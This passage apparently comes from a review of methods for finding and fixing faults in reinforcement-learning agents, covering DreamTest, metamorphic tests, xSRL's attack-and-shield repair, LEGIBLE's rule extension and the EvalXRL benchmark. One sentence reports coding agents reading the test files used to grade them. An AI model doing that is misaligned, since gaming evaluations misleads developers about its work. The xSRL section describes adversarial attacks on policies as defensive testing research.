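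Xu and colleagues counted only new failures because many search programs start from failures in the training records and may find them again. With one search rule on the driving task, DreamTest produced 36.8 failures in 50 runs, but 33 of them exactly repeated recorded cases. The other 3.8 were nearly all of the same kind.

Even new failures may share a single fault. A car that turns too late may leave the road on hundreds of different bends. Xu and colleagues group failures by how the agent moved, but they acknowledge the groups are only a rough guide to the underlying causes.

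The predictor was also much weaker when the target space had never come up in training. Given one parking layout where the agent fails and one where it succeeds, it gave the failing layout the higher score about 82% of the time, but only 63% of the time for these new target spaces. Guessing would give 50%. In four other tests with unfamiliar situations, such as unusual starting positions for the parking car, the figures were between 75% and 81%.

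### What the test counts as failure

All of these experiments used a simple test for failure, such as a collision, a fall or leaving the road. Many of the flaws described in earlier sections would pass such a test. Here are some examples of tests that would miss them and tests that would catch them:

| Fault | Test that would miss it | Test that would catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic-light controller that keeps flipping its signals | Too few cars pass per second | Queues exceed a set length |
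| Frog that never jumps onto a log | The frog drowns | The frog fails to reach a lilypad |
| Agent that runs past the coin | The character dies or gets stuck | The character finishes without the coin |
| Car that drives on near an ambulance | The car hits something | The car doesn't pull over in time |

A developer can write the tests in the right-hand column only after thinking of the fault. Even with the right test, a search through millions of runs would find nothing if the simulator can't move the coin or include an ambulance, and the developer could easily mistake that result for evidence that the policy is safe.

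Researchers have looked for tests that don't require a full description of correct behaviour. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) describes one that reports a bug whenever another policy does better from the same situation. Another test, which *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also discusses, makes a situation easier and reports a bug if the agent now fails. For example, if a car crosses a junction safely among five other vehicles, it should also cross safely if one of them is removed.

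These tests can reveal mistakes that nobody has described, but someone still has to define what makes one policy's run better than another's, or which changes make a situation easier. The car that ignores ambulances would pass the junction test, because removing a vehicle doesn't change the car's mistake.

Kang and colleagues use a second policy to filter out impossible situations that a search program generates, such as a car that starts too close to a wall to stop. They count a failure only if this policy, trained independently, succeeds from the same start. The filter also discards real failures that both policies share.

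A viewer can recognise bad behaviour without having defined it beforehand. For example, readers of *AgentSpy*'s reports noticed that some coding agents had read the test files used to grade them. But viewers often miss errors shown on the screen, and most missed the strategy agent's faulty predictions.

People and programs can work together, as they did when experts noticed a damaged base regaining health and wrote a rule to find other cases. A search could also supply clips of failing runs for a person to watch, which would avoid the problem of selecting clips by the agent's own Q-values. The person would still have to work out what the failures have in common.

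### xSRL: attacking a policy and patching it

Most of these search methods stop once they have found a failure. *xSRL*, by Shefin and colleagues, also includes a way to repair the policy. It starts from the graph of the agent's behaviour mentioned earlier, in which each group of similar states has estimates of reward and risk.

A developer then attacks the policy by forcing the agent to take harmful actions in the high-risk states. Comparing the graphs from before and after the attack shows where interference does the most damage. The repair is a shield, a rule that checks each action before the agent takes it:

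if Q_risk(s, a) > threshold, use the action from a separate safety policy instead

In a simulated navigation task, attacking half of the high-risk states cut the agent's safety score by about 72%. Adding a separate safety policy greatly reduced the damage without retraining the original agent.

This mainly tests how well the agent resists interference. The harmful actions come from the attacker, so the agent may never take them by itself. The attack could show that a car is easy to sabotage near a cliff without revealing any mistake in its normal driving.

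Shefin and colleagues also ran studies with 270 participants, who watched the agent succeed normally, fail under attack, and succeed under attack with a patch. Participants saw the risk and reward estimates for single moments, a plain graph without those estimates, or the full xSRL graph. They answered questions about what the agent would do in a risky state, why, and whether it would reach its goal. They also said which of two agents was safer.

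| Explanation | Correct answers, unpatched agent | Correct answers, patched agent | Picked the safer agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates only | 48% | 69% | 70% |
| Plain graph | 60% | 74% | 84% |
| xSRL | 60% | 77% | 81% |

xSRL's combination did little or no better than the plain graph, although the paper presents these results as confirming that the combination is the most effective explanation. Picking the safer agent doesn't show that people had found a fault, since they may have based their choice on the videos, which showed one agent failing and the other succeeding. Nobody asked them to plan an attack or choose a patch, so the debugging procedure remains untested on people.

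The graphs were also inaccurate. They correctly predicted 63% of the original agent's actions, 43% of its actions when it was under attack, and 32% to 34% of the patched agents' actions. Even a developer who understood such a graph perfectly would often mispredict the agent's next action.

### LEGIBLE: applying the agent's own rules more widely

Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues (2025), in *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, look for places where a policy does the right thing in one situation but not in a similar one. Their method, LEGIBLE, works like this:

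1. A program records 600 episodes and extracts simple rules that describe the agent's choices. In Pac-Man, one rule is that the agent avoids going north if there is a wall to the north.
2. A person states which situations are equivalent. In Pac-Man, a rule for north should also hold for east, south and west after turning everything by 90 degrees.
3. The program creates the missing versions of each rule.
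4. It runs the agent again and forces it to obey them.
5. If the average reward rises significantly, the agent hadn't fully learned the general rule.

For instance, the agent may avoid walls to the north but waste moves walking into walls to the east. The program doesn't need a definition of failure for this, since the reward shows whether the rule helped. Unlike a list of crashes, the rule also gives the developer a readable description of the weakness.

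Tappler and colleagues tested the method on six versions of Pac-Man and five driving tasks. In Pac-Man, between 8% and 16% of LEGIBLE's rule sets revealed a weakness, compared with at most 4% of randomly generated ones. But random rules did better on three of the driving tasks. On the basic motorway task, 14% of them revealed a weakness, against 5% for LEGIBLE. A rate of 5% is hard to tell apart from chance, because at the significance level the researchers used, up to 5% of rule sets with no real effect could appear to help.

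The program then combines the useful rules and enforces them whenever the agent acts, which repairs the policy without retraining it. On a faster version of the motorway task, this raised the average reward from 48 to 194, while training the agent for twice as long raised it only to 74. At a road junction, the rules raised the average reward only slightly, from 11.5 to 12.7.

The gains are impressive, but they are measured in reward. If the reward is wrong, as with the traffic-light controller, the method could make the policy better at the wrong thing. The method also needs a correct decision to start from. If a car never pulls over for ambulances, the program has no rule about pulling over to extend to other lanes. The researchers didn't test whether reading the rules helps people understand the weaknesses better.

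### A benchmark that scores repairs

xSRL and LEGIBLE each come with their own tests, so their results can't show which kind of explanation is most useful for fixing an agent. EvalXRL, the repair benchmark that Rachum and colleagues designed, would compare methods on the same faults. The language model that does the repairs can use its explanation method as often as it likes within a budget. HIGHLIGHTS is among the candidates, along with reward breakdowns, saliency maps and decision trees. The August 2026 paper leaves the first trial to a follow-up.

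The repair score, the share of lost performance that the model restores, means little without a comparison. The model therefore also attempts each repair with no explanation method, and with a plain description of the fault. The main result for each method is its gain over having no explanation:

gain = score with the method − score without any method

Suppose a sound agent earns 90 points and the broken one earns 40. Without an explanation, the model's repair raises the broken agent to 65 points, recovering half of the 50 lost points, for a score of 0.5. With HIGHLIGHTS clips, the repair raises it to only 60 points, for a score of 0.4, so the gain from the clips is −0.1.

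Rachum and colleagues predict that at least one method will make repairs worse for at least one fault. They expect this to happen when an explanation accurately describes a symptom but not its cause. For example, clips of the cooling agent with the faulty temperature sensor might correctly show it overcooling the building. The model might then increase the penalty for using energy instead of correcting the sensor reading.

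To detect such harm, they will also calculate the score without cutting it off at zero. If a bad repair takes the agent from 40 points down to 30, the ordinary score is 0, the same as for a repair that changed nothing, but the uncut score is −0.2. Each combination of method and fault will have at least six runs. A large table of results would probably contain some apparent harm by chance, so they will use a statistical correction to limit the share of false discoveries.

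Some of the planned faults may be too easy for this comparison. The model can read the code, so it could find a discount factor of 0.3 without watching the agent. If it repairs a fault almost perfectly with no explanation, even an excellent explanation can barely improve its score. The planned faults that involve no coding error, such as a cooling agent trained on summer weather that has to work in winter, should be more informative.

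### Would help for a coding agent also help a person?

Rachum and colleagues argue that an explanation that doesn't help a language model is unlikely to help a human developer, because the model reads quite literally. They don't assume that whatever helps a model will also help a person, so they call the benchmark a filter and not a substitute for studies with people.

The first part of this argument is doubtful for behaviour summaries. A coding agent can run the policy thousands of times and calculate whatever it needs, so five clips may add nothing. A person with ten minutes and no programming skills might learn a lot from the same clips. People may also notice odd movement in a video that a model misses, especially if the model gets the clips as still images or text. A low score for HIGHLIGHTS would therefore be weak evidence against showing clips to people.

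A model's high score wouldn't automatically transfer to people either. A model might make good use of a table of 10,000 Q-values that no person would read to the end. Saliency maps misled people partly because they assumed that a highlighted object was the agent's goal, and a model might not make that mistake.

Rachum and colleagues cite one study in which language models reached the same conclusions as people when evaluating explanations, and a warning in another that models don't always reproduce the spread of human behaviour. They suggest comparing the model's verdicts with those of about 12 people who have software experience. These people would make predictions about the agent rather than repair it, so that their programming skill wouldn't affect the result. This is a sensible first check, but 12 people are too few to show which explanation methods transfer.

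Each method comes with a package of instructions, examples and tools, and better instructions could raise its score without any change to the explanations. Rachum and colleagues propose testing short and long versions of the same package. A person who watches a HIGHLIGHTS video never sees those instructions, so a developer could learn nothing about the video from a gain that depends on them.
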